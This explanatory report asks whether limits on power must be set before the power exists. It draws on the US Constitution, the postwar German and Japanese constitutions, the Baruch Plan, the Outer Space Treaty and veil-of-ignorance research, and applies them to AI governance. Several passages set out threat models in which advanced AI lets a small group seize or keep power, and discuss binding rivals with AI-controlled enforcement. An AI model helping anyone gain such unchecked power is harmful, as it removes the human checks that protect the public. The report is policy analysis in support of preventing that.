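# Historical founding moments as precedents for limiting power before it arrives: four cases and their lessons for AI governance

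## The question and the four cases

This report is about whether a limit on power has to be in place before the power it constrains. Most writing about constitutions and arms treaties, which are among the main tools for limiting power, is about the broader questions of what the limits should be and whether they hold. Some writers on artificial intelligence expect advanced AI to give its controllers an extraordinary amount of power, and they argue that whoever wins control of it will not accept limits once they know they have won. Four historical cases can be used to test that argument: the making of the United States Constitution, the postwar constitutions of West Germany and Japan, the failed Baruch Plan for the international control of atomic energy, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967.

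### Why the order might matter

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, applies the argument to American politics. Today virtually everyone in the United States might agree that no person or tiny group should be able to take complete control of the government, and society could act on that agreement. As AI develops and it becomes clearer who might gain massive power from it, those people will do more to keep and enlarge their power, and it will be too late for a restriction that hardly anyone would have opposed earlier.

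Part of this argument is that people accept limits more readily while any of them might end up on the losing side. The other part is that power, once it arrives, could disable whatever might have restrained it. The political economist Andrew Hall, in *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), compares an AI developer with a drug company. If a drug company behaves badly, victims can sue it, regulators can punish it and rivals can take its customers. A developer with a decisive lead in AI might face none of this, since it could use its systems to outthink the regulators and outmanoeuvre the rivals.

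However, people have sometimes limited rulers who already held power. Hall's own essay gives the example of the English Crown, which often manipulated or broke the terms of its loans before 1688. After the revolution of 1688–89, the Crown needed Parliament's assent for major changes to taxes or loan terms. Hall follows the economists Douglass North and Barry Weingast in arguing that monarchs kept to the bargain because Parliament funded the state and could credibly threaten to remove them. The limit held, even though it came late, because the king needed other people's money and cooperation. Much of the case for acting early therefore depends on whether some future ruler could do without both.

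### Checks, promises and entrenched rules

A *check* is a rule or body that lets someone other than the power-holder block, review or end a use of power, such as a court that can strike down a president's order. A president's resolve to issue only lawful orders is not a check, even if it is sincere, because only the president can enforce it.

That resolve is a promise, and a promise depends on the person who makes it. Hall's example is Frederick the Great, the eighteenth-century king of Prussia. Frederick believed in religious tolerance, a free press and the abolition of torture, but no structure obliged his successors to share those beliefs.

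An ordinary law is firmer than a company's own policy because the company cannot drop it. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a company can adapt a voluntary framework, while legislation is much harder to change. In 2025 California passed SB 53, a transparency law for companies that develop the most advanced AI models, but a later legislature can repeal it by the same procedure.

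*Entrenchment* means making a rule harder to change than ordinary law. Amending the United States Constitution usually requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress to propose a change and three-quarters of the states to ratify it, so any thirteen of the fifty states can stop an amendment that the other thirty-seven want. A group too small to pass a change but large enough to prevent a supermajority is a *blocking minority*, and entrenched rules survive largely because of such groups. Some constitutions also forbid certain amendments altogether. Almost all modern constitutions use entrenchment, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Constitutionalism* describes New Zealand's constitution as consisting almost wholly of ordinary statutes.

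Checks and entrenchment are easily confused. A rule that is very hard to amend checks nobody if only the power-holder can enforce it, and an effective check can be in a statute that the next majority repeals. More entrenchment is not always better. In *Amendment* (1999), the philosopher Peter Suber writes that a constitution nobody can legally change becomes less suited to its circumstances until the risk of revolution grows, while a majority "momentarily enraptured with a new idea" can overturn one that is too easy to change. Treaties resemble entrenched rules in that no party can rewrite one alone, but most let a party leave after giving notice.

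A *founding moment* is a short period in which people write or rewrite the basic rules of a state or an international regime. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists treaties, constitutions and transfers of power as moments that have been unusually "sticky", meaning that decisions made then tend to last. A *window* is the time during which people can adopt a check because those who might oppose it are willing to accept it or unable to stop it. Founding moments and windows need not coincide. Governments may write the rules of a new regime while one of them is able and willing to block every serious limit.

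Acting early also means acting with less information. GovAI's *Stable Agreements in Turbulent Times*, a report on legal tools for agreements made in advance, points out that the prospect of radical change is the reason to make them and also the reason nobody knows what they should contain. Amodei similarly argues that in 2023 and 2024 the dangers of AI were visible only in outline, so a detailed statute might have imposed pointless requirements and missed the largest risks. He sees a "window of opportunity" now, and credits it to plain evidence of AI's risks, early signs of its economic effects and a public backlash against leaving it unregulated.

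*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues nearly the opposite, that the chance to limit power disappears as the power becomes visible, whereas Amodei thinks this visibility creates the chance. Both could be right if there is a period in between when people can see roughly what they are regulating and nobody is yet strong enough to refuse. Past cases can help to answer whether such a period exists and how long it lasts.

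### Why people ask this about AI

Rulers have always needed other people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) notes that even a dictator relies on soldiers to fight, civil servants to administer and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's AI model Claude should behave, describes this dependence as a natural check, because a clearly illegitimate act becomes difficult or impossible when enough people refuse to go along with it. Advanced AI could remove the check by doing the work instead. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei worries about too few "fingers on the button", so that one person or a handful could operate an army of drones with nobody else's cooperation. AI could also help such a group stay in power, since strikes and civil disobedience lose their force if machines can replace the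 strikers, and a new ruler could even replace the supporters who helped with the coup. According to Forethought, the danger depends on AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and much of it also depends on armies and governments choosing to deploy that AI in key roles. But Forethought recommends that safeguards be in place before AI can meaningfully assist a coup.

### The four cases

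In 1787 delegates from the American states met in Philadelphia to revise the Articles of Confederation, under which the national Congress could ask the states for money but could not enforce its decisions. They wrote a new constitution instead, and the National Archives' *The Constitution* describes the result as a powerful central government created by people wary of centralised power. By June 1788 enough states had ratified the constitution for it to take effect. The Bill of Rights, ten amendments that protect individual liberties, followed in 1791.

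West Germany and Japan adopted new constitutions under Allied occupation after the Second World War. The power at issue was the state's, which a dictatorship in Germany and a military-dominated government in Japan had used for conquest. Japan's constitution took effect in 1947 and West Germany's, the Basic Law, in 1949. Both are still in force.

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations in June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would have controlled all dangerous atomic activity, and the United States would eventually have given up its bombs. The Soviet Union would not accept the terms and tested its own bomb in August 1949.

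The Outer Space Treaty opened for signature in January 1967, with the United States and the Soviet Union among the first to sign. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit and bars countries from claiming the Moon or other celestial bodies as territory. It came into force that October and remains the basic law of space.

| Case | Power at issue | When the power appeared | When people negotiated the limits | Outcome |
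|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A strong central government | March 1789, when the Constitution took effect | May to September 1787; Bill of Rights, 1789 to 1791 | In force since 1789 |
| West Germany | A rebuilt German state | Old regime surrendered May 1945; sovereignty largely restored May 1955 | September 1948 to May 1949 | In force since May 1949 |
| Japan | A rebuilt Japanese state | Old regime surrendered August 1945; sovereignty restored April 1952 | February to November 1946 | In force since May 1947 |
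| Baruch Plan | Atomic weapons | First test July 1945 | From June 1946 | No agreement |
| Outer Space Treaty | Military and territorial use of space | First satellite October 1957; first Moon landing July 1969 | Mainly 1966 | In force since October 1967 |

The phrase "before new power arrives" fits some of these cases better than others. In the American case, the checks arrived with the power. There was little central authority to limit until the Constitution created it, and the same text gave the new offices checks on one another. James Madison defended the design in *The Federalist 51* (1788), writing "You must first enable the government to controul the governed", and then oblige it to control itself. But not every limit was in place at the start. The Concord Monitor's *New Hampshire Ratifies the U.S. Constitution* recounts that the new government was due to start work on 4 March 1789.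 The Bill of Rights became law on 15 December 1791, according to the National Archives, so the government ran for almost three years without it.

In Germany and Japan, the checks followed the destruction of an old power. Foreign troops occupied both countries, and neither had an army to resist them. The drafters knew from recent experience which abuses to guard against, an advantage that people writing rules for a wholly new power do not have. In these two cases, "before" means before a very weak state recovered.

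Baruch spoke ten months after the United States had dropped two atomic bombs on Japan. His plan came before the arsenals of thousands of warheads, but one side already had the weapon and the other did not, and that probably mattered most in the negotiations.

The Outer Space Treaty came closest to limiting power before it arrived. Governments agreed that nobody could own the Moon before anyone had walked on it, and most of the activity that the treaty now governs was still decades away. But satellites had been orbiting the Earth for nine years, and the treaty did not restrict the long-range missiles that both superpowers already had, whose warheads would pass through space.

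The cases also differ in who can enforce the result. Courts and legislatures can hold a government to its constitution, at least where officials obey them. No such body had authority over both the United States and the Soviet Union, so an agreement between them had to rest on *verification*, each party's means of checking that the others are keeping it, and on each side's judgment that keeping it was worthwhile. The worries about AI include both a coup inside one country, which is a constitutional problem, and a race between two countries, which is much more like the atomic one.

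### What the evidence can show

Theory and laboratory experiments can isolate a cause. An experimenter can tell one group of players what positions they will hold, withhold that information from another group, and compare the rules that the two groups choose. No historian can do that with 1787. But laboratory players usually bargain over modest sums, and the experimenter enforces their decisions. Nobody can count on such enforcement when the rules are meant to restrain a government with an army.

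The documentary record shows who wanted what, and when. The Philadelphia delegates met in secret, but a record of their votes survives. The National Archives' *Voting Record of the Constitutional Convention, 1787* reproduces the page for the final vote, two days before the signing. Readers can use such documents to trace a concession from one draft to the next. Other documents need more careful reading. Madison wrote *The Federalist 51* for a New York newspaper during the ratification campaign, as advocacy as well as analysis. Even a complete archive can't show what would have happened if the same people had tried five years later.

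Counts across many constitutions and arms agreements supply some of the missing comparison. They also guard against generalizing from famous cases. Three of these four produced lasting law, but that doesn't show how often such attempts succeed. Counts are less useful for identifying causes, because a country that entrenches rights firmly may be one whose politicians would have respected those rights anyway.

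Current AI proposals are evidence of what people want and which precedents they rely on. Most are too recent, or too far from adoption, to show whether their checks would hold under pressure. Some of the people making them also have a stake in the outcome. Amodei, for example, recommends rules that would apply to the company he runs and to its competitors.

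## Why rivals may agree more easily before they know who will hold power

In the 1960s, economists developed the idea that people accept limits on power more readily while they might still end up on the losing side. They wanted to explain why self-interested people would agree to a constitution at all.

### Choosing rules without knowing one's position

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked how many members of a group should have to agree before the group can act. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* takes the point of view of one self-interested member. The harm this member can expect from the group's decisions falls as the required number rises, and it disappears under unanimity because every member has a veto. But the time and effort needed to reach agreement rise too, steeply so near unanimity, when anyone can hold out for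 better terms. The member wants the rule that minimizes the two burdens combined. For decisions that might take away property or basic rights, the potential harm is so great that the best rule is close to unanimity, while a smaller majority can decide routine business. So a purely self-interested person might want to entrench some rules and not others.

In this account, people agree to fair rules out of self-interest. They can't tell whether they will be in the winning or the losing coalition on any future question, so a rule that favours winners could just as easily hurt them. Economists call this ignorance of one's future position the *veil of uncertainty*. A party that expects to govern about half the time, for example, has reason to want courts that can stop a government, even though those courts will sometimes stop its own.

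Buchanan and Tullock also set out the conditions under which someone would push for a self-serving rule instead. That person would need to foresee which questions will come up and how a generally efficient rule would settle some of them. Another rule would have to settle those questions more to the person's liking, and the gain would have to outweigh the losses on all the other questions. Everyone else would also have to agree to the self-serving rule. Buchanan and Tullock accept that people can often predict the issues and the outcomes, but they think that hardly anyone could do the full calculation, and that the need for general agreement rules out favours for a small group anyway.

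However, they assume that a constitution needs everyone's consent, and they set aside the question of who chooses the rules for choosing rules. Founders of real states have seldom needed unanimity, so a faction that can foresee its own advantage may be able to write it into the constitution.

They also accept that the theory fails where one group already dominates. A group that holds power and expects to keep it has no economic reason to accept rules that give everyone else an equal say. Differences in wealth or class do not by themselves prevent agreement, as long as people can move between groups and coalitions keep shifting. But the theory has little to offer a society split into fixed camps, one of which dominates. Writers on AI now make essentially the same claim about timing, that limits on power are easier to agree on before anyone holds it.

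It is harder to work out who will gain from a rule when it is general enough to cover many cases or will last through years that nobody can foresee. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a column about Geoffrey Brennan and Buchanan's later book *The Reason of Rules*, explains that this uncertainty makes people much more likely to agree on rules than on particular outcomes, though whether it could ever produce unanimity is an open question. The legal scholar Vermeule (2001) adds that a long enough horizon can have the same effect because people cannot predict what their descendants will be like, an idea that also came up among the delegates at Philadelphia.

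The philosopher John Rawls's *veil of ignorance* is the idealised version of this uncertainty. The review *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains that the people in his thought experiment do not know their own or anyone else's social status, race, gender, assets, abilities or temperament. Rawls asks what principles they would choose, and treats the answer as a guide to what is just. His veil is hypothetical, whereas Buchanan was interested in uncertainty that people really have. Econlib, an economics website, gives Buchanan's standard example, the rules on liability for accidents. Drivers know a great deal about themselves, but they don't know whether they will cause the next accident or be its victim, so almost all of them might agree on who should pay.

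Rawls's veil of ignorance is hypothetical, so a philosopher can assume as much ignorance as the argument requires. How uncertain people are about their future positions when they negotiate a real constitution depends on their circumstances, and they may not be uncertain at all. In the blog post *Magna Carta Club*, a lecturer on public choice, the economic study of politics, objects to Buchanan on these grounds. The lecturer argues that a few constitutional rules may fit the theory but most permanently lock in existing political advantages, citing the United States Constitution as evidence. Only the historical record can settle this disagreement.

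### A worked example

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies the theory to two great powers approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can do. The case for an early deal between them rests on three premises.

An early deal between two rival powers to share power depends on both being risk-averse, meaning that each prefers a certain share to a gamble that would bring the same amount on average. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a country would prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources after superintelligence to a 20% chance of controlling everything. The rivals must also be uncertain who will win and roughly agree about the odds. Finally, the deal must still bind the winner once the uncertainty is over, because otherwise it would not protect the loser.

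In an example from Forethought, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources, and one of them is going to gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. The winner will control 10,000 units and the loser will fall to 1. They could agree now to take 5,000 each instead.

The example assumes that both powers have logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase in resources is worth the same to them, whether from 1 unit to 10 or from 1,000 to 10,000. On this scale, 1 unit has a utility of 0, 100 units have a utility of 2, and 10,000 units have a utility of 4. A power with a 50% chance of winning therefore has an expected utility of 2, the same as if it were guaranteed 100 units. It would get 5,000 units from the even split, which is fifty times as much.

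For a power whose chance of winning is *p*, the gamble is worth 10^(4*p*) units. If one side pulls ahead, the smallest amount that it will accept rises quickly:

| Leader's chance of winning | Least the leader would accept | Least its rival would accept | Surplus left to bargain over | Would the leader accept 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6 | 8,409 | Yes |
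| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,689 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 | No |

With an 80% chance of winning, the leader would still accept an even split, although the gamble would yield about 8,000 units on average. It starts to reject equal terms at about 92%, where it values the gamble as much as a guaranteed 5,000 units. Unequal deals remain possible after that. At 95%, the leader wants at least 6,310 units, and its rival would gladly accept the remaining 3,690. At 99%, the leader demands 91% of the total. Rivals might therefore still reach an agreement very late, but it would leave the leader dominant and do little to limit its power.

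These thresholds depend heavily on how much the powers fear losing. With square-root utility, a milder form of risk aversion, the leader would refuse an even split once its chance of winning passed about 70%. If both powers cared only about the average number of units, no deal could improve on the gamble at any odds. The argument also doesn't apply to rulers who want total control for its own sake and see half the world's resources as a failure, as some may.

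The powers may also disagree about the odds. If each put its own chance of winning at 80%, both would still accept 5,000 units. If each put it at 95%, together they would demand more than 12,600 units when only 10,000 were available, and negotiations would fail even though neither had pulled ahead.

Even a power that is behind has reason not to wait for its luck to change, because the surplus shrinks on average with time. Suppose that the leader's chance is 80% today, and that next year's news is equally likely to move it to 65% or 95%. The surplus would then be either 9,577 or 3,689 units, an average of 6,633, compared with 8,409 today. Forethought proves that the expected surplus shrinks from any starting point, because neither side can predict which way its best estimate will move, and a shift towards certainty reduces the surplus by more than an equal shift towards even odds increases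 it.

The leader has some reason to hold out, because its bargaining position improves on average over time. In the same example, the gamble is worth 1,585 units to it today and an average of 3,354 next year. Forethought answers that the rival can offer better terms now, using the surplus that delay would destroy, so both sides would gain by settling early. This assumes that two hostile governments can bargain easily and that the leader trusts the rival to deliver what it promises.

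### Why an opportunity might close early

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives three reasons to think that some opportunities will disappear before superintelligence can help with them. One is that the veil of ignorance will lift as people learn who will hold power.

Governments are also setting precedents now. Today's norms on autonomous weapons could affect how many drones countries build later. The paper, published in March 2025, predicted major new agreements on the use of outer space by around 2027 and noted that the last significant one had barely changed in nearly 60 years.

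Countries can take years to negotiate a treaty or set up an institution, and superintelligence would not necessarily make this much faster. Political terms usually last for years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer. If AI progress is fast enough, the people in charge when the rapid progress begins will still be in charge when the important decisions come, and they may have little time to learn what they need to know.

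Precedents and time lags would be reasons to act early even if everyone remained willing to share power. Negotiators can prepare for a time lag by drafting a treaty in advance and leaving it unsigned until they need it. But a draft alone won't help once rivals learn who will hold power, because the future winner may no longer want to sign. Precedents can also do harm, since a weak rule that governments adopt in a hurry can last as long as a good one.

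### What stops the winner from breaking the deal

In Forethought's example, a power that knows it has won gets 5,000 units by keeping the agreement and 10,000 by breaking it. Its rival can see this in advance, so the promise may be worth very little when the two sides make it. Not knowing who will win gives them a reason to sign, but it doesn't make the winner any more likely to gain from complying later. Governments usually keep treaties partly to protect their reputations and avoid sanctions, but neither concern matters much to a country that dominates all the others.

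A rule is *self-enforcing* if the parties keep it because breaking it would leave them worse off. North and Weingast argue that the English settlement after 1688 was self-enforcing because a king who broke the terms of a loan would have gained once and then risked losing his funding and his throne.

Forethought lists three conditions under which two rival powers could hold each other to a deal by threatening to retaliate. Each must be able to see what the other is doing, no single breach can be decisive, and both must care enough about the future to give up an immediate gain. The English settlement met these conditions fairly well. Lenders would notice if the king did not repay them, and defaulting on one loan could not have freed him from Parliament permanently. A king who expected to fight more wars would also need to borrow again. A race to build advanced AI might fail the first two conditions,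 since a country could develop a decisive lead in secret.

The worked example also gives a rough idea of how strong the threat would have to be. Suppose a power with 5,000 units tries to take everything, and will have 10,000 if it succeeds and 1 if it fails. This is the same gamble as before, so with logarithmic utility it should try only if it is more than about 92% sure of success. A rival with a one-in-ten chance of defeating the attempt would deter it. With square-root utility, the rival would need a chance of about 30%. But a decisive strategic advantage means success is almost certain, so a ban on using it would come too late. An agreement has to stop either side from gaining that advantage.

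Forethought considers several ways to hold two powers to an agreement. The two powers could grow in step and retaliate against small breaches before they become large ones. Cold War treaties similarly used satellites and on-site inspections to check the size of nuclear arsenals. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty also limited defences, so that each side stayed vulnerable to the other and had less to gain from breaking the agreement. By analogy, each power might keep some means of disabling the other's AI. But one of them might still build the decisive technology in secret.

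The powers could also use AI to bind themselves. A country might give an AI system control of retaliation, so that it would respond to a breach even if the country's leaders no longer wanted to. Or it might install a system that would damage the country itself if it broke the deal. Its rival would then have to verify that the system would do this, so inspectors would face much the same problem as before, but with a different object to inspect.

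A more ambitious idea is a jointly built military force controlled by AI systems bound to enforce the agreement. In the past, any force strong enough to police the great powers would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought thinks AI could change this if both sides helped design the systems and could check the systems' motives. Alternatively, the powers could gradually merge some functions, as European states did with trade policy and, in many cases, currency. Merging functions comes closest to the English case because it would make each side depend on the other.

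Forethought is unsure whether any combination of these would hold, though more hopeful than not. The two powers need to make the deal while neither is clearly ahead, but most of the new enforcement devices need AI that both governments would trust with weapons, which may not exist until later. The first signatories would therefore be relying on untested devices, and disagreement over enforcement helped defeat the Baruch Plan.

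### The risk of deciding too soon

Forethought thinks the main objection to early deals is that the parties know so little when they make them. They may later see that they reasoned badly, for instance because they gave away a claim to future wealth before they could imagine what they might do with it. Being sorry to have lost is different, because a deal can turn out badly for someone who reasoned well. A family that insures its house and never has a fire has made no mistake.

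In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for an equal share of national wealth. But hyperinflation had made many people desperate, and few knew anything about shares, so most sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums. Wealth ended up extremely concentrated among a small group of insiders.

An expiry date would limit the damage from a bad agreement. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because its signatories did not know what Antarctica's resources would turn out to be worth, and Forethought suggests that this may have made the treaty possible. But if one side is much stronger when the agreement expires, it can demand better terms. Both sides might even race to become stronger as the date approaches. The expiry date would then bring back the problem the early agreement was supposed to solve.

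Forethought also proposes a cap on how much anyone can stake, such as 10% of an individual's eventual claim on future resources. If the two powers applied the same cap and split only a tenth of the winner's 10,000 units equally, the winner would keep 9,500 and the loser would have 501. With even odds and logarithmic utility, this would give each side nearly four-fifths of the benefit of a full even split, because most of the benefit comes from avoiding ruin. But the winner would still control about 95% of everything, so a deal can insure the loser well while doing almost nothing to limit power.

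A third safeguard is to let people cancel agreements they should never have made. Courts already release people from some contracts signed under duress or by mistake, or with grossly unfair terms. Forethought would consider going further, so that a later review could void a deal if one party had seriously misjudged it on the information available at the time. Losing would not be sufficient grounds. The parties might agree in advance to let a future AI model decide. But whoever decides would have to distinguish an honest mistake from regret at losing, and a powerful winner would want to control them.

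The objection is much stronger against early agreements that settle a question people may not yet understand, such as a treaty dividing up the resources of space, than against ones that postpone it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an agreement not to send settlement probes beyond the Solar System, at least for a time or without widespread approval, so that there is time to think about how to govern what comes next. A rule against any one person taking complete control of a government also keeps later choices open. Rivals can take advantage of the veil to agree on such checks without knowing what a good future looks like.

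### Laboratory tests

Experimenters can create a small veil of ignorance by having people choose a rule before being randomly assigned positions. Most of these experiments are about sharing money, so they bear on constitutions only indirectly. *Laboratory Results on Rawls's Distributive Justice* (Frohlich, Oppenheimer and Eavey, 1987) tested Rawls's predictions that people behind a veil would agree unanimously and that they would choose the principle that does most for the worst-off.

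In *Choosing Justice*, Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992) report on 98 experiments with groups of five students in Canada, the United States and Poland. In the basic design, the students read about four principles for distributing income: maximise the lowest income, maximise the average income, maximise the average after setting a minimum income, or maximise the average after limiting the gap between rich and poor. They had to pass a test on these principles, and then practised with payments of $1 for every $10,000 of income. Each student drew a slip from a bag to find out which income they would receive.

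The group then had to choose one principle by secret ballot. They could talk for as long as they liked, and took about 25 minutes on average. If they agreed, the experimenters picked a distribution that fitted their principle and assigned the five incomes at random. If they did not agree, the experimenters picked a distribution at random.

Groups reached unanimity surprisingly easily. Of the 83 that needed it, 76 succeeded, and all seven failures were in Poland, where the experimenters had mistakenly called for a vote after five minutes. But Rawls's second prediction was badly wrong. Of the 81 groups that chose a principle, only one chose to maximise the lowest income and ten chose to maximise the average. About three-quarters chose to guarantee everyone a minimum and then maximise the average. Students said they did not want anyone to starve, but people should be able to earn as much as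 they could above the minimum.

This pattern fits the idea that uncertain people want protection from disaster more than they want equality. It held when Frohlich and Oppenheimer increased the differences between rich and poor, when they gave students a $40 credit and told them they were choosing how to share losses, and when they removed every mention of justice from the instructions. The results show that people behind a veil can agree. But nobody in these experiments chose with full knowledge of their own position, so we can't tell how much of the agreement was due to the veil. Students with little at stake and no history of conflict might have found a compromise anyway.

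Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) made that comparison in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who remained after comprehension tests. Each participant joined a group that harvested trees for a bonus from four fields, which ranged from poor to rich. An AI assistant could either help those with the worst fields or collect as many trees as possible, which in practice meant helping those with the best fields. In one part of the design, some participants chose the assistant's rule before they knew which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

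People behind the veil were more likely to tell the assistant to help the worst-off. Their odds of doing so were 9.3 times the informed group's in the first study, which was small, and 2.6 and 2.2 times in the two largest. The effect also appeared when participants knew that the other players were bots. It did not reach statistical significance when Weidinger and colleagues replaced the descriptions of the rules with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so a rule's wording may matter as well as when people choose it. Earlier laboratory studies had also tended to find that a veil makes people give more priority to the worst-off. However, participants in these studies had only two rules to choose from, and neither was the guaranteed minimum that most of the student groups had preferred.

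Weidinger and colleagues then gave the participants new fields at random and asked which rule they would choose for another round. This step bears most directly on whether an early agreement can last. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the worst-off now had a rich field and could gain by switching rules. Among them, 66% of those who had first chosen behind the veil kept their rule, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start.

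The gap probably overstates the veil's own effect. The informed people in this comparison had all started with poor fields and chosen a rule they knew would help them, so it is not surprising that many dropped it once it no longer did. Even among those who chose behind the veil, about a third of the people with a reason to switch were willing to do so. A constitution with millions of supporters might survive losses on that scale, but one defector is enough to break an agreement between two great powers. In the two studies with bots and with unlabelled rules, Weidinger and colleagues found no significant difference in how many people kept to their choice.

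The reasons people gave are also a problem for the simplest version of the theory. In the first study, attitudes to risk explained about 6.5% of the variation in choices behind the veil, whereas mentions of fairness explained about 51%. Participants gave these reasons after they had chosen, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made for other reasons. But if the result is right, the veil works partly by making people think about fairness, and not only through risk aversion. That might make ordinary citizens more loyal to an early agreement than Forethought's arithmetic implies, though it is less clear that it would have the same effect on a government in an arms race.

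Weidinger and colleagues in the end paid everyone the maximum harvesting bonus of £1.50, whatever they had chosen. The other "people" in most of the studies were bots, and the extra round never took place. Frohlich and Oppenheimer's students had somewhat more to gain, but they too were choosing how to divide an experimenter's money. Most importantly, the participants could not disobey. Someone who regretted the rule could not seize another player's trees or take over the AI assistant, and the students could not stop the experimenters from paying according to the principle their group had chosen.

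## The United States Constitution, 1787 to 1791

The delegates who met at Philadelphia in 1787 knew a good deal about their own positions, unlike participants in veil-of-ignorance experiments. The notes that James Madison of Virginia took of the debates show that delegates sometimes reasoned from uncertainty about the future and sometimes bargained using advantages they already held.

### A Congress that could not raise money

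The Articles of Confederation, which left Congress dependent on the states for money, took effect in March 1781. All thirteen states had to consent to any change. The Center for the Study of the American Constitution's *Introduction to Ratification in Massachusetts* (2023) describes two attempts to give Congress money of its own. In February 1781, Congress asked for a 5% duty on imports to pay off the war debt. Massachusetts took fifteen months to agree, and its leaders grew less willing to strengthen Congress after the British defeat at Yorktown in October 1781. Rhode Island refused, which defeated the plan. Congress tried again in 1783 with a duty limited to 25 years, but New York blocked it.

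Massachusetts taxed its citizens to pay its share of Congress's bills, and western towns with little cash suffered most. In 1786 indebted farmers there began closing the courts to stop creditors from seizing their property. Daniel Shays, a former army captain, led some of them against the federal arsenal at Springfield in January 1787. Congress could not raise troops in time, so Boston merchants paid for most of the militia that put the rebellion down. In February Congress called a convention to revise the Articles of Confederation.

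In *Forces and Mechanisms in the Constitution-Making Process*, the political theorist Jon Elster (1995) finds that new constitutions almost always follow a crisis of some kind. Without one, people have no urgent reason to settle their differences, and he says efforts in Canada after 1982 and Poland after 1992 stalled for this reason. The American economy was fairly healthy in 1787, but many people believed that Congress and the states were governing badly. Elster thinks this belief, accurate or not, explains the convention.

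The convention met from 25 May to 17 September, with 55 delegates from every state except Rhode Island. As Elster points out, they ignored their instructions by writing an entirely new constitution, sending it to specially elected conventions instead of the state legislatures, and letting it take effect once nine states had ratified. The Articles of Confederation let any single state veto an amendment, which made them harder to amend than the Constitution that replaced them, yet they lasted only eight years. The veto had given the other states a reason to go around the amendment rule.

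### Checks in exchange for power

The Constitution let the new government tax people directly, regulate trade and raise an army, but it also gave different parts of the government ways to block the use of these powers. A bill must pass both houses of Congress, and the president can veto it, though a two-thirds vote in each house overrides the veto. The president commands the armed forces, but only Congress can declare war, and it can't fund the army for more than two years at a time. The Senate must approve treaties and senior appointments. The House can impeach the president, and the Senate can then remove the president from office. Federal judges keep their posts during good behaviour, and since 1803 the Supreme Court has struck down federal laws that conflict with the Constitution.

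Article V protects these checks with the supermajorities described earlier. When there were thirteen states, any four could block an amendment. Congress must call a convention to propose amendments if two-thirds of the state legislatures ask for one, but no such convention has ever met. The Constitution has 27 amendments, including the ten in the Bill of Rights.

The new powers needed the states' consent, so a state could ask for a check in return. The small states did this most openly. Each state had one vote in the old Congress, and the small states wanted to keep that equality in at least one house of the new Congress. James Wilson of Pennsylvania complained that seven states with less than a third of the people could then overrule the other six.

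On 30 June Gunning Bedford of Delaware warned that if the large states dissolved the Confederation, the small states would find "some foreign ally, of more honor and good faith" (Teaching American History, *CC Day 32*). Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania replied five days later: "This country must be united. If persuasion does not unite it, the sword will." He added that the gallows would finish the sword's work (Teaching American History, *Thursday, July 5*). Both sides then backed down a little. Bedford explained that he had meant only that foreign creditors would side with the small states if the large ones broke faith, and another delegate said that Morris was only predicting what anarchy would bring. Elster notes that negotiators often retreat by turning a threat into a warning about events beyond their control.

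On 16 July the convention gave each state an equal vote in the Senate, by five states to four with Massachusetts divided. Delegates from the large states met privately the next day and decided not to challenge the result, according to Teaching American History's *Tuesday July 17 Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. Wilson and Madison still thought equal votes were unjust. The small states won because the large states wanted a union that included Delaware and New Jersey, which for the moment could refuse to join.

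### Did the delegates choose behind a veil?

The debate about western states is the best test of the veil of uncertainty, because those states did not exist yet and nobody could be sure who would live in them. Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts feared that they would oppress commerce and drain the wealth of the Atlantic states. In the debate of 14 July, which Teaching American History's *CC Day 42* reproduces, he argued for limiting the number of new states. His motion would have stopped their representatives in the lower house from outnumbering those of the original states.

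Roger Sherman of Connecticut answered that the delegates were providing for their children and grandchildren, who were as likely to live in the new states as in the old. Economists later developed nearly the same argument from a long horizon. Gerry replied that some of those children would stay behind, and he did not want them at the mercy of the ones who left.

George Mason of Virginia had appealed to fairness three days earlier, according to Madison's notes for *Wednesday, July 11*. He asked whether the convention should sacrifice what it knew to be right because the result might favour states that did not yet exist. He also argued, more practically, that western settlers would refuse to join the Union, or would soon revolt, if the old states did not treat them as equals.

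Gerry's motion failed by five states to four, with Pennsylvania divided. Sherman and Mason got the result they wanted, although Sherman's own state voted for the cap. Virginia, the Carolinas and Georgia voted against it, and southerners had reason to think that western growth would help them. Mason predicted that the southern and western population would be the majority within a few years. He was wrong about the South, since the North grew faster. The delegates knew less about their future positions than they realised, but their ignorance couldn't act as a veil because they were confident in their forecasts.

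Despite uncertainty about the future, other delegates were equally quick to predict which rules would favor their own states. On 5 July Morris asked who could say whether he or his children would be living in the same state a year later. But later that day, he proposed fixing the number of representatives permanently so that the West could never outvote the Atlantic states. Bedford observed that Georgia, which had a small population, was siding with the large states because it expected to become one of them.

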